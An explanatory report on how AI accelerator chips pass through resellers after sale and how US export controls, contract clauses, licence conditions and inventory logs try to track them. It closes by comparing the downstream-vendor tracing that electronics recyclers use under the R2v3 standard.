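# Tracking where AI accelerator chips go after they are sold

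## How AI chips are sold and who answers for them afterwards

An AI accelerator is a chip for training or running artificial intelligence models. The best-known ones, such as the H100 and the B200, come from the US company Nvidia. Most of these reach their users inside a server, a computer that holds several accelerators along with processors, memory and network links. Since October 2022, the United States has required exporters to get a licence before sending the most capable accelerators to China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, grants the licences and polices the exports under the Export Administration Regulations.

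A server can change owners several times after it leaves the factory, and each sale puts another company between the chips and the officials responsible for tracking them. Epoch AI, a research group, counts allegations of diverted or missing chips totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100). Proposed remedies include contract terms, certification of later buyers, and audits. Whether they can work depends first on who in the sales chain can know where the chips go.

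### The sales chain

Buyers can get Nvidia's chips directly from Nvidia, from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, or through distributors and resellers (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). A few large companies, including Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, handle most of the distribution. They rarely deal with the final customer and instead work through smaller resellers scattered around the world.

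Suppose one server takes the longest route, to a data center in Southeast Asia. Nvidia sells the accelerators to the server builder and knows how many it sold and to whom. The builder mounts them in a server and sells it to a distributor, but may not know who buys it after that. The distributor sells the server to a reseller, normally after a know-your-customer check, which is an inquiry into the buyer's identity, owners and business. These checks mostly consist of collecting the business name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements that the buyer provides. Some sellers also compare these with the local business register. The reseller is the first party on this route to deal directly with the data center, so it is the first with a real chance to notice that a customer has no building or no power supply for the machines it has ordered.

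The freight forwarder, which arranges transport, knows what boxes it is shipping and where, but has little reason to know what the servers will do. When goods leave the United States, the exporter or its forwarder must file the shipment's details in a government database, the Automated Export System, which issues a transaction number as proof of filing. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can read these filings, but the public cannot. A commercial invoice and an air waybill or bill of lading travel with the goods, and the receiving warehouse makes its own record of their arrival. These records cover only one journey. When a reseller abroad sends the server on to another foreign country, nobody has to make a new filing in the American system, and the reseller and its own forwarder produce the next invoice and waybill.

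The operator at the end of the supply chain knows which chips it has installed, but sellers further up mostly do not. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, notes that exporters generally cannot see whether a customer passes the chips on. Sellers can pass duties down the chain by contract. According to TechRadar's *China somehow got its hands on advanced Nvidia chips, despite the sanctions*, Dell told Reuters that its distributors and resellers must comply with export controls, and that it acts, up to ending the relationship, if it becomes aware of one that does not. But this depends on Dell finding out, and an ordinary sale includes no means of informing the seller about the next buyer.

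According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS's licence applications and export filings record cumulative shipments, not what is on a site today, and its record-keeping rules do not require owners to keep inventory logs. Operators with a Data Center Validated End-User authorization did have to keep these logs and report twice a year. BIS removed this authorization in a rule issued in November 2026, according to law firm Holland & Knight's alert *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

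National sales figures do not show where chips end up. Singapore has few end users, but it accounted for nearly 18 percent of Nvidia's sales in 2025, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. Nvidia was then reporting sales by billing address, so the figure reflects where it sent invoices.

Export law has names for these parties and movements. A *consignee* is the recipient named on the shipping papers, which may be a reseller or a warehouse. The *end user* is the party that finally operates the chips. A *reexport* takes a controlled item from one foreign country to another, while an *in-country transfer* passes it to a new user or a new use within the same country. For example, a reseller in Singapore makes a reexport if it trucks a server to a data center in Malaysia, and an in-country transfer if it sells the server to another firm in Singapore.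 Both can be lawful. *Diversion* means moving a product to a place, user or use other than the authorized one. The shipment to Malaysia would be a diversion if the licence covered only a customer in Singapore.

### Location, user and use

That definition contains three things that one might want to check: where the chips are, who has acquired them, and what the computing is for. Avellar and Grunewald sort their verification methods the same way. US rules stopped treating the first as a stand-in for the other two some time ago, so they no longer assume that China doesn't have a chip just because the chip hasn't gone there.

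In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters that a company, wherever it is located, needs a licence to receive advanced chips if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. An inspector could therefore find every server in Kuala Lumpur, as the paperwork states, and the sale would still be unlawful without a licence if the operator's parent company had its headquarters in Shenzhen.

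Remote rental separates a chip from its beneficiary more thoroughly. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in 32 server racks, to an Indonesian telecoms company. According to 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, a Shanghai start-up called INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health, was renting their computing power. The headline of PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* described the chips themselves as making "their way to China", but in a rental the hardware stays with its owner. A check on the racks' location or on the company operating them would have found nothing wrong, even though the chips were doing work for a customer in Shanghai.

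This was legal at the time. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the customer. The rule of November 2026 narrows this position considerably, but its legal basis is open to doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pressed Congress for a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new statutory authority to regulate remote access.

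Even knowing who rents the chips does not establish what they are used for. The new rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). So the same Chinese tenant on the same racks may need a licence for one job and not for another. The rule also covers remote access used to train a model that then goes to a Chinese company, whoever rents the machines. To confirm compliance, an auditor would have to learn something about the computation itself. The amount of computing is a poor guide to its purpose, because some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptionally large amounts, as Avellar and Grunewald concede. Evidence of use may not establish location either, since a cloud provider's billing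 logs can show how much computing each customer bought without showing where the machines are.

### US controls on sales to China, 2022 to 2026

The rules against which anyone would check these claims have moved several times.

- October 2022: BIS released its first controls on advanced computing chips on 7 October, a history that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts.
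- October 2023: BIS revised those controls, and from 17 November 2023 it also required licences for companies with Chinese headquarters wherever they operate.
- April to July 2025: the Trump administration moved to stop sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had tailored to the earlier limits, as the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* relates. In July it reversed the decision. Quartz reported Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, in Beijing that month and already pressing to sell China better processors.
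- January 2026: BIS opened a path to licences for chips of the H200 class, on conditions that include a ceiling on shipments to China and Macau relative to US sales, set out in the Federal Register (2026).
- November 2026: BIS published a rule on remote access, in force since 19 November.

The last step is meant to stop customers from getting around the hardware controls through data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's Indonesian case was an example of this, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* describes wider concern about rentals across Southeast Asia.

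As of December 2026, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to China and the other countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also needs one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS added because of the risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for these five countries: chips bound for a company with US headquarters need no licence if the exporter reports the transaction. The United Arab Emirates has a separate licence requirement, with an exception for dealings that involve only preapproved entities. The interim final rule also ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced.

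Supplying advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world now requires a licence if the data center will give companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau remote access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", at one site or across linked sites. A chip's total in these units is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs a little under 2,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or nearly 16,000 units, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, the figure TechCrunch also gave. The racks in Indonesia held three times as many chips, and newer ones. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

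### Who is liable after a resale

US export law still applies to a controlled chip after it has left the country and been sold. The US government's phrase for this is "the law follows the goods". A foreign reseller that reexports a controlled chip without a required licence breaks American law even if it has never had a presence in the United States. BIS can impose civil penalties on the reseller on its own authority. The Justice Department handles criminal cases, which require an indictment and, for a defendant abroad, extradition.

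Companies that sold the chip earlier face much less liability. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the regulations also count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. Under BIS guidance, a seller must inquire if a transaction shows a red flag, such as an order out of proportion to the buyer's business or a configuration unsuited to the declared site. It also may not "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales staff to steer customers away from discussing end use.

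If the reseller in Singapore ships its server to Shenzhen without a licence, the reseller is clearly liable. The distributor is liable if it knew, or if it approved an order that should have prompted questions. The same test applies to the server builder and Nvidia, but they had less information to act on because neither dealt with the reseller. Liability is therefore clearest for a small foreign firm, whose records US investigators may be unable to obtain without help from its government, and least clear for the large American companies that could afford to investigate. A seller that does ask questions and receives a consistent set of lies has probably done what the law requires.

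The November rule counters this by requiring suppliers to ask questions. When a shipment needs no licence, the supplier must tell the recipient about the 12-million threshold, and that anyone who uses or passes on the items to exceed it for D:5 customers must first get a licence. The supplier must also ask whether the data center's own customers belong to that group. If the recipient refuses or is unable to answer, the supplier has a warning sign and something close to knowledge, which makes it risky to proceed without an answer. The rule does less about false answers, which someone still has to check.

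### What BIS can check itself

Checking falls first to BIS, which carries out *end-use checks*, visits or inquiries to confirm that exported goods are with the declared user. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, put the number at about 1,000 in 2021, for everything BIS controls. Roughly one in ten took place before the licence was granted, to check that the buyer was legitimate, and the rest after shipment. More recently, Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* gave a figure of about 1,500 a year and reported that a single export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. These figures come from his think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, not from BIS. If the region still has only one officer, that person covers four of the five countries that BIS added to its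 licence list in November.

The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. That would be about double the 2023 budget, based on the working paper's statement that $10–12 million was about 5 percent of it. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would close the gap. Inspectors also need to know which chips should be in a building. In 2023, CNAS called the lack of a reliable record of where chips were supposed to be a primary enforcement problem, and proposed a registry of exported chips. Three years later, Avellar and Grunewald were still recommending that BIS set one up.

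### What "verifiable" means

Proposals for closing the gap tend to promise that chips will be traceable or their destination verified, but these terms can cover anything from a signed form to a physical inspection of the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald define verification as obtaining information that determines "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has violated export controls. This definition is a sensible start, but it doesn't quantify the confidence required or set a deadline. A deadline matters because discovering a violation three years late, after the chips have already trained several models, is useful for prosecution but little else.

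A claim about a chip counts as verifiable here only if an outsider could detect that it was false, with a stated probability and within a stated time. An outsider, such as BIS or an independent auditor, is anyone who neither sold the chip nor holds it. Grunewald, for example, aims for a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. CNAS set a looser target of 90 percent confidence that nobody had smuggled 10,000 chips or more in any six-month period, which a program could meet while missing a diversion of several hundred. Both targets concern where chips are. Claims about who ultimately controls the operator, or what a tenant runs on rented racks, need their own probabilities and deadlines.

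## What contracts, licences and end-user certificates require

Most claims about a chip that an outsider could try to disprove appear in sales contracts, certificates signed by the buyer, or licence applications to BIS. A contract binds only the companies that signed it, but export law binds whoever holds the chip, including later owners who don't know who first owned it.

### Promises between buyer and seller

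An *end-user certificate* is a buyer's signed statement of who will use the goods, where and for what. The buyer gives it to the seller, who can use it to support a licence application. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS, an auditor or the exporter compare the certificates for a random sample of chips with the licence, purchase order, invoice and shipping records. This would expose a buyer whose certificate names a data center in Kuala Lumpur while the air waybill names a warehouse in Hong Kong, but not one that forged all the papers to agree. A certificate also records only what the buyer intended on the day of signing, and a reseller that has not yet found a customer cannot truthfully name one. If the buyer lied, the seller may be able to sue, and prosecutors can use the signed certificate as evidence.

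In a *resale ban*, the buyer promises to keep the goods or to sell them only with the seller's written consent. Requests for consent create a record of resales, but only by honest buyers. If the buyer breaks the promise, courts normally award compensation for a loss, and a server builder that was paid in full may struggle to show that it lost anything when the servers went to the wrong country. The contract can instead fix a sum in advance. The threat to stop supplying the buyer probably matters more, at least to a company that wants to order again.

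A seller such as a server builder cannot completely ban a distributor from reselling, because resale is the distributor's whole business. It needs a *flow-down clause* instead, which obliges a buyer to impose the same duties on whoever buys next. For example, the distributor might promise to sell only to customers who accept in writing all the terms it accepted, including this promise. If customers don't have to make the same promise, the duty ends after one further sale. Each contract is held only by the two companies that signed it, so the server builder sees only the distributor's signature unless the clause also requires buyers to send copies up the chain.

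An *audit right* allows the seller, or an auditor it appoints, to inspect the buyer's books or premises. It produces a record only if the seller uses it, though a buyer's refusal would also be informative. The seller may prefer not to use it, because an audit costs money, irritates the customer, and may give the seller the "knowledge" on which its liability depends. BIS forbids sellers from deliberately avoiding such knowledge, but it would be hard to prove a violation if all the seller did was leave an optional right unused.

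In *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, the law firm Morrison Foerster advises hardware suppliers, data center operators and cloud providers to include audit rights, grounds for suspending or ending the contract, and a duty to cooperate with end-use checks, all "to the extent feasible". The firm adds that leaving out any one measure does not necessarily make a compliance program inadequate. The duty to cooperate would be the most useful to BIS. Avellar and Grunewald note that following chips through foreign owners requires access to company records and perhaps to buildings abroad, which is often impractical without an agreement with the other government. A buyer's contractual consent could make this access easier to get, but it would not replace the host government's permission.

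### Know-your-customer checks and red flags

In a know-your-customer check, the seller questions the buyer and keeps the answers, but the buyer promises nothing. The seller may later have to show that it asked enough questions. The usual checks collect little beyond basic company details, so Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to require more in high-risk cases. The seller would collect the owners' names and percentage holdings, the directors' names, the facility's address and the intended use. It would then check the names against several US government lists, including the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods.

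Commercial software can do much of this screening, but if its company data are old or incomplete, a buyer with a hidden owner passes. Avellar and Grunewald also accept that the check is done before a sale and cannot monitor the chips afterwards.

In May 2025 BIS published a policy statement on training AI models and a list of *red flags* for AI chips, which are warning signs that oblige a seller to inquire further. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS regards it as a red flag if a cloud provider anywhere will use the chips to train models for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The concern is that such models could serve weapons programs or military intelligence.

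Morrison Foerster also describes more practical warning signs: the buyer has no history in the business or cannot explain what the chips are for, a company that appears nowhere in the shipping papers makes the payment, or somebody asks for new labels or unusual storage. BIS specifically identified a mismatch between the order and the site's power, cooling and floor space. This is one of the better tests because a grid connection is harder to invent than a business history. A thousand H100s can draw 700 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the servers.

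Ownership is harder to check. The licence requirement depends on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered, as BIS reminded exporters in its May 2026 guidance. A seller dealing with a company in Japan or Germany therefore has to trace that company's owners up to the ultimate parent, using registers that may not list them.

The November 2026 rule made part of this inquiry compulsory. Both the original exporter and foreign resellers must warn buyers about the remote-access threshold, a duty that Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) places at section 744.24(e) of the regulations. The seller must also tell the buyer to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects sellers to obtain and keep records of the data center's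 checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls those customers.

In effect, the US government has written a flow-down clause into every unlicensed sale. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit binds later holders, even those who had no part in the original transaction, so a company can breach it without having signed anything. But the compulsory clause covers only remote access, and it does not oblige a reseller to tell the manufacturer who bought the chips.

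Law firms differ on how strictly to read the duty to ask. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if the data center withholds information about its customers. National Law Review describes withholding this information as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before proceeding. A cautious supplier would hold the shipment under either reading.

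Truthful answers can still hide a large total. The 12-million threshold combines sites only if they are linked, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers and stay below it every time. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) had reported this concern nine months earlier from a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Several members thought the threshold would have to be about ten times lower if a customer could split a job across roughly ten clusters. This kind of evasion suits work that divides easily. If the customer connects the clusters to run as one system, they may count as linked, but each supplier would have to find out about the others.

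BIS also claims that the restriction predates the rule. Its October 2023 controls covered chips destined "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS now says these words also covered computing power rented from third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats this retroactive reading with open disbelief, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. Rentals such as the one in Indonesia looked lawful at the time under BIS's own published advice. If BIS's new reading prevails, a supplier that carefully recorded its customers' Chinese tenants in 2024 may have created evidence against itself, and could be worse off than one that never asked.

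### The January 2026 conditions for H200 sales to China

A *licence condition* is a promise to the government in return for permission to export. The most detailed set for AI chips is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026. It covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS used to presume that it would deny licences for such exports to China and Macau. It now decides case by case, provided that the applicant meets nine requirements:

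1. Report how many units it has shipped to US customers, along with the chip's main specifications and any changes to them since launch.
2. Show that the exports will not delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity needed to make similar or better chips for them.
3. Show that the total processing performance exported to China and Macau is no more than 50 percent of what US customers have received in the same product since its launch.
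4. Confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons uses, and that no barred party is involved in the deal or will get remote access.
5. Obtain the Chinese recipient's know-your-customer procedures for keeping such parties out, and send BIS a description.
6. List the intended remote users that are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.
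7. If the recipient rents out computing power, verify that it will observe the same bans. It also may not transfer model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to undisclosed users without BIS's authorization, or give barred parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips.
8. Describe the physical security at the recipient's site.
9. Confirm that an independent US laboratory will review every shipment before export.

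The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. It confirms that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the application states. It may choose a representative sample from each batch instead of testing every chip. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) wrote that the testing verifies "performance and security", but the rule requires the laboratory to check only specifications.

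The test can therefore establish that a crate contains H200s and not something faster. It ends before the chips leave the country, so it produces no evidence of where they go. The laboratory could record serial numbers for inspectors to look for later, but it is not required to. Tang and Tran explain that sending the chips through the United States also allows the government to collect a 25 percent tariff on chips that would otherwise go directly from Taiwan to China.

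The volume cap doesn't help locate chips either. If US customers have received 600,000 H200s, the manufacturer may export up to 300,000 to China and Macau. BIS counts units in its introduction to the rule but processing performance in the binding text. The two methods give the same limit for a single model but could give different limits if BIS added several models together. Either way, BIS calculates the ratio from the exporter's shipments and doesn't count smuggled chips, so the cap limits licensed sales, not the number of chips in China. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would allow Chinese buyers just under a million H200s.

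Tang and Tran also write that licensees must restrict resale. None of the nine requirements does this directly. The restriction comes from the licensing policy for later movements. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes that it will deny licences for reexports to China and transfers within it. A Shanghai company that wants to sell its H200s to another firm in the city needs a US licence that it will almost certainly not get, which on paper is stricter than most contractual resale bans.

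BIS can punish a transfer inside China if the offender has a parent company within its reach. In January 2026 it reached a $1.5 million settlement with a European company whose Chinese subsidiary had passed chipmaking items to a factory on the Entity List, according to Morrison Foerster. A buyer with no foreign parent and no business in the West is harder for BIS to punish.

The exporter makes most of these promises, but the recipient must keep them. The exporter describes the recipient's security, lists its remote users and verifies its intentions, mostly with information from the recipient. If the recipient later gives a military institute access, it violates American law in a country where American officials have little power, and the exporter can plead that it was deceived. Tang and Tran consider verification inside China "structurally very difficult", because owners can redirect chips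 after import and shell companies can hide who benefits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security reserved the right to check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate and promised to do so routinely. It did not say how often or by what means. It expected the policy to bring in 100 more licence applications a year and to add 28.3 hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. That seems like little time to trace a data center's remote users to their ultimate parent companies.

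### The inventory logs that BIS abolished

None of the January conditions requires the recipient to report later which chips it still has, but an earlier program did. BIS created the Data Center Validated End User authorization in 2024 so that operators it had vetted could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they had to keep inventory logs and submit reports twice a year.

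The logs gave inspectors a number to check their own count against. Avellar and Grunewald note that inspectors don't need a log in crude cases, since an inspector who knows only that a company bought a very large number of chips will become suspicious if its building is too small to hold them. But to detect the loss of 200 chips from a hall of 10,000, the inspector needs a list, preferably with serial numbers.

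The operators compiled the logs themselves, so the logs proved little without a visit. If an operator sold chips the day after filing a report, even an honest log would not have shown BIS the sale for six months, which is all the time Grunewald allows for detecting a diverted chip.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have split the data center authorization in two, according to Mondaq. A universal version would have limited where an operator could place its computing power, and a national version would have capped the number of chips per country. BIS kept its general program for validated end users when it abolished the data center authorization in November 2026, according to National Law Review.

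The same November rule also requires sellers to report sales made under the exclusion for US-headquartered customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The seller must report each sale to BIS by the first business day of the following month, listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, the quantity and the date. These reports arrive sooner than a semi-annual log, and they cover resellers. But they record sales, not what customers still hold, and National Law Review does not list serial numbers among the required items. If a data center in Johor buys 500 servers under the exclusion in February, BIS will learn of the sale by early March, but these reports will not show whether the servers are still there in August.

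### A chain of four sales

Suppose a server builder in California sells 125 servers, each with eight H100s, to a distributor in Texas. The distributor sells them to a reseller in Osaka, which sells them to another in Nagoya, which sells them to a data center operator in Tokyo. None of the companies has a Chinese parent, and none of the sales needs a licence. The builder's contract forbids unlicensed supply to China and requires each buyer to pass on the same terms. The Nagoya reseller leaves those terms out of its contract with the Tokyo operator.

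| Sale | Terms passed on? | Who can sue under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Builder to distributor | Yes | The builder, but the distributor has kept its promise |
| Distributor to Osaka reseller | Yes | The distributor, but the Osaka reseller has kept its promise |
| Osaka reseller to Nagoya reseller | Yes | The Osaka reseller, because Nagoya broke its promise |
| Nagoya reseller to Tokyo operator | No | Nobody, because the operator promised nothing |

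A few months later, the Tokyo operator ships 25 of the servers to Shenzhen and rents out the 800 chips in the others to a start-up in Shanghai. Only the Osaka reseller has a straightforward contract claim, but it has been paid, may have lost nothing, and would have to bring the claim against its own customer, Nagoya. The builder has the most reputation to lose, but it has no contract with Nagoya or Tokyo. It could have a claim if the distributor had guaranteed the conduct of all later buyers, which a distributor would be reluctant to do, or if the later contracts had given the builder a right to enforce them.

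Export law restricts the operator beyond what the contract says. The operator has reexported chips to China without a licence and exceeded the remote-access threshold of roughly 750 H100s, and the missing clause does not permit either. Its absence could help the operator in a criminal case, however, because prosecutors bring these cases where they have evidence of knowing or willful misconduct, and a signed clause would have shown that the operator knew the rules.

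Until November 2026, leaving out the clause was a private matter between Nagoya and the Osaka reseller, unless Nagoya knew what the operator intended. Since then, Nagoya has itself violated US regulations if it left out the clause and also failed to give the compulsory warning about remote access. The reseller, the distributor and the builder are liable only if they knew of the plan or ignored signs of it.

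Quite possibly, none of them would notice. If the distributor audited the Osaka reseller, it would find a contract with every clause in place. The last American export filing names that reseller, so a BIS officer would have to start there, obtain its records to find the Nagoya company, and obtain the Nagoya company's records to find the Tokyo one. Each company could delay or refuse. Japanese customs might stop the shipment to Shenzhen if its papers described the goods correctly, but the rental involves no shipment.

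A clause requiring every buyer to send the builder the next buyer's name and the serial numbers within 30 days would have revealed the omission. The builder would have expected Nagoya to report on 125 servers, and the missing report would have shown where tracking stopped. Nagoya could still have reported a false buyer, so someone would have had to contact or visit the named company.

The result would also differ in Malaysia. Until November 2026, US rules required licences for about 40 countries, and for companies headquartered in China and similar destinations wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Malaysia was not among those countries. Now each of the last three sales would need a licence, unless the recipient had American headquarters. The seller would have to apply to BIS before the servers changed hands, which would give BIS a name and address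 to check. Selling without a licence would be an offence that prosecutors can prove without showing what happened to the chips afterwards.

### Whom the terms bind

The main argument for these instruments is that they leave records. US rules require companies to keep export records for five years, so an investigator who learns of one diverted server has invoices, certificates and customer files to follow. Duties to inquire also make it riskier for a large seller not to know where its products go. In July 2025, for example, an American supplier of chip-design software agreed to an administrative penalty of $95 million and forfeitures of $45 million over exports to a Chinese company on the Entity List, according to Morrison Foerster. Congress has since approved a 23 percent increase in BIS's budget for fiscal year 2026, with several million dollars set aside for enforcement involving semiconductors.

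A company formed to carry out one illegal sale will sign any document the seller requires. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of export documents as low in effectiveness, meaning that a moderately resourced opponent acting alone can defeat them. They rate enhanced know-your-customer checks as medium because sophisticated buyers can still get through. These ratings are judgments rather than test results, but the two researchers are not opponents of export controls. They acknowledge that most of their proposed methods depend to some degree on material supplied by the exporter or chip owner.

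Each argument is right about a different kind of company. The terms should work best on distributors and server builders that want to stay in business, since they can lose more than a sale over a missing document or an unanswered question. The terms have much less effect on a reseller with few assets and no plans to order again. Smugglers therefore have a reason to buy through such resellers, which are also the hardest sellers for American investigators to reach.

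None of these instruments gives a probability that a false statement will be detected, and only the semi-annual logs set regular dates for accounting for chips after delivery. Well-drafted terms can still make detection easier. An inspector who has the last buyer's address, the number of servers and their serial numbers can check the claim in one visit, while one who has only the name of the Osaka reseller must first trace two more sales.

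## How recyclers trace hazardous electronics to their final destination

Electronics recyclers had to trace goods through several buyers long before chip sellers did. An old computer contains lead and other toxic substances as well as copper and gold. It often passes from a collector to a dismantler, then to companies that each specialize in one material, and sometimes to a country where workers burn the cables in the open for the copper. A bank that disposes of 2,000 computers deals only with the collector, much as a server builder deals only with its distributor.

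Two voluntary standards are meant to make the rest of the route traceable. R2, the more widely used, belongs to Sustainable Electronics Recycling International (SERI), a US nonprofit. SERI offers the current version, R2v3, for free in its *R2v3 Documents Library*. The other standard, e-Stewards, belongs to the Basel Action Network, an environmental group that campaigns against the trade in toxic waste. Some shipments also fall under older and stricter laws: the US rules on hazardous waste and an international treaty, the Basel Convention.

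### What R2v3 controls

R2v3 has ten core requirements for every certified site and six appendices for particular activities. SERI's *Summary of R2 CORE Requirements* (2021) lists five "focus materials" that need special handling: circuit boards, batteries, mercury, glass from cathode ray tubes (the bulky screens of old televisions) and polychlorinated biphenyls, which are toxic compounds once common in electrical parts. A broken or untested device that contains any of these also counts as a focus material. An untested server contains circuit boards, so it needs special handling from the moment it arrives.

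The recycler must keep records of everything that comes in, what it becomes during processing, and what goes out. When the recycler dismantles a server, the record changes from one machine to a number of kilograms of steel, cable and boards. The recycler may not store material that costs money to get rid of, such as tube glass, for more than a year. Without this limit, a company could collect fees for taking the glass, pile it up in a warehouse and go out of business.

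Tracking ends at *final disposition*, when recovered material can go back into manufacturing or the recycler has documented that a piece of equipment works and holds no data. SERI's *R2v3 Appendix Applicability Guidance* (2020) gives smelters as an example of a final process.

### Appendix A, step by step

Few recyclers own a smelter, so nearly all of them pass controlled material to other companies, which R2 calls *downstream vendors*. Appendix A covers these transfers. The main steps, which SERI's *Podcast 9* explains to recyclers, are as follows:

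1. The recycler writes a plan with the processing method and final disposition for each focus material it receives.
2. It chooses vendors and checks each of them before the first shipment.
3. It draws a flowchart of the vendors, the materials they receive and how they process them.
4. It either tracks every controlled material to final disposition or registers its part of the chain with SERI.
5. It ships the material and keeps proof of receipt, with a description, the quantities, the dates and evidence that any export was lawful.

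A recycler's flowchart of downstream vendors must give each vendor's name and location, according to SERI's *Transparency vs. Downstream Vendor Qualifications*. A recycler that has registered its chart must register any change before it ships to a new vendor. If an auditor finds that the chart omits a vendor, the omission is a major nonconformity, the more serious of the two grades. An auditor can find an omission only by comparing the chart with other evidence, such as invoices or shipping papers, so a recycler that also keeps the sale out of those papers is much harder to catch.

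The recycler must do a light check on vendors that have their own R2v3 certificate, under requirement A(7), and a fuller check on all others, under A(8). The certificate must cover the work in question, so a vendor certified only for repairs doesn't qualify under A(7) to shred circuit boards. *R2v3 Certification Transition*, from the recycling auditor NSF, adds a requirement for outside audits of uncertified vendors that wipe data.

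| | Certified vendor, A(7) | Uncertified vendor, A(8) |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, health and safety | Certificate covering the relevant process | Documented management system, which nobody need have certified |
| Legal compliance | Certificate, plus conformance with any export rules | Current list of permits and licences |
| Data wiping, if any | Certificate covering it | Outside audit |
| Evidence of transfer | Proof of receipt | Records of each transfer from one company to the next |
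| Companies further down | No further checks if the recycler registers its chart | Checks on each one, until a certified vendor or final processing |
| Effect on the recycler's own audit | No added time | Can take longer and cost more |

Even the fuller check relies heavily on documents. A recycler that sends boards to an uncertified shredder must confirm that the shredder has assessed the hazards and put the necessary controls in place. SERI's *Qualifying non-R2v3 Downstream Vendors for Materials Recovery* explains that the recycler need not obtain copies of the shredder's workplace test results or site closure plans. Only the transfer records are evidence of whether the shredder handled a pallet of boards properly, since the other documents help show only whether it could.

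### Where a recycler may stop looking

Under R2v3, a recycler no longer has to trace the whole downstream chain. SERI's *Verifying the entire downstream chain* confirms that the recycler may stop tracing at the first certified vendor if it has checked that vendor under A(7) and registered its own part of the chain. The reasoning is that an auditor has already examined the vendor's onward shipments, so checking them again would duplicate the work.

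To register, the recycler fills in a form and uploads the flowchart as a single document or spreadsheet. SERI warns in *Register Your Downstream* that it does not verify or approve what recyclers submit. It keeps the charts confidential. According to SERI, the certification body that audits the recycler automatically receives the file name, the last revision date, and the number of certified and uncertified vendors, but it must get the chart itself from the recycler.

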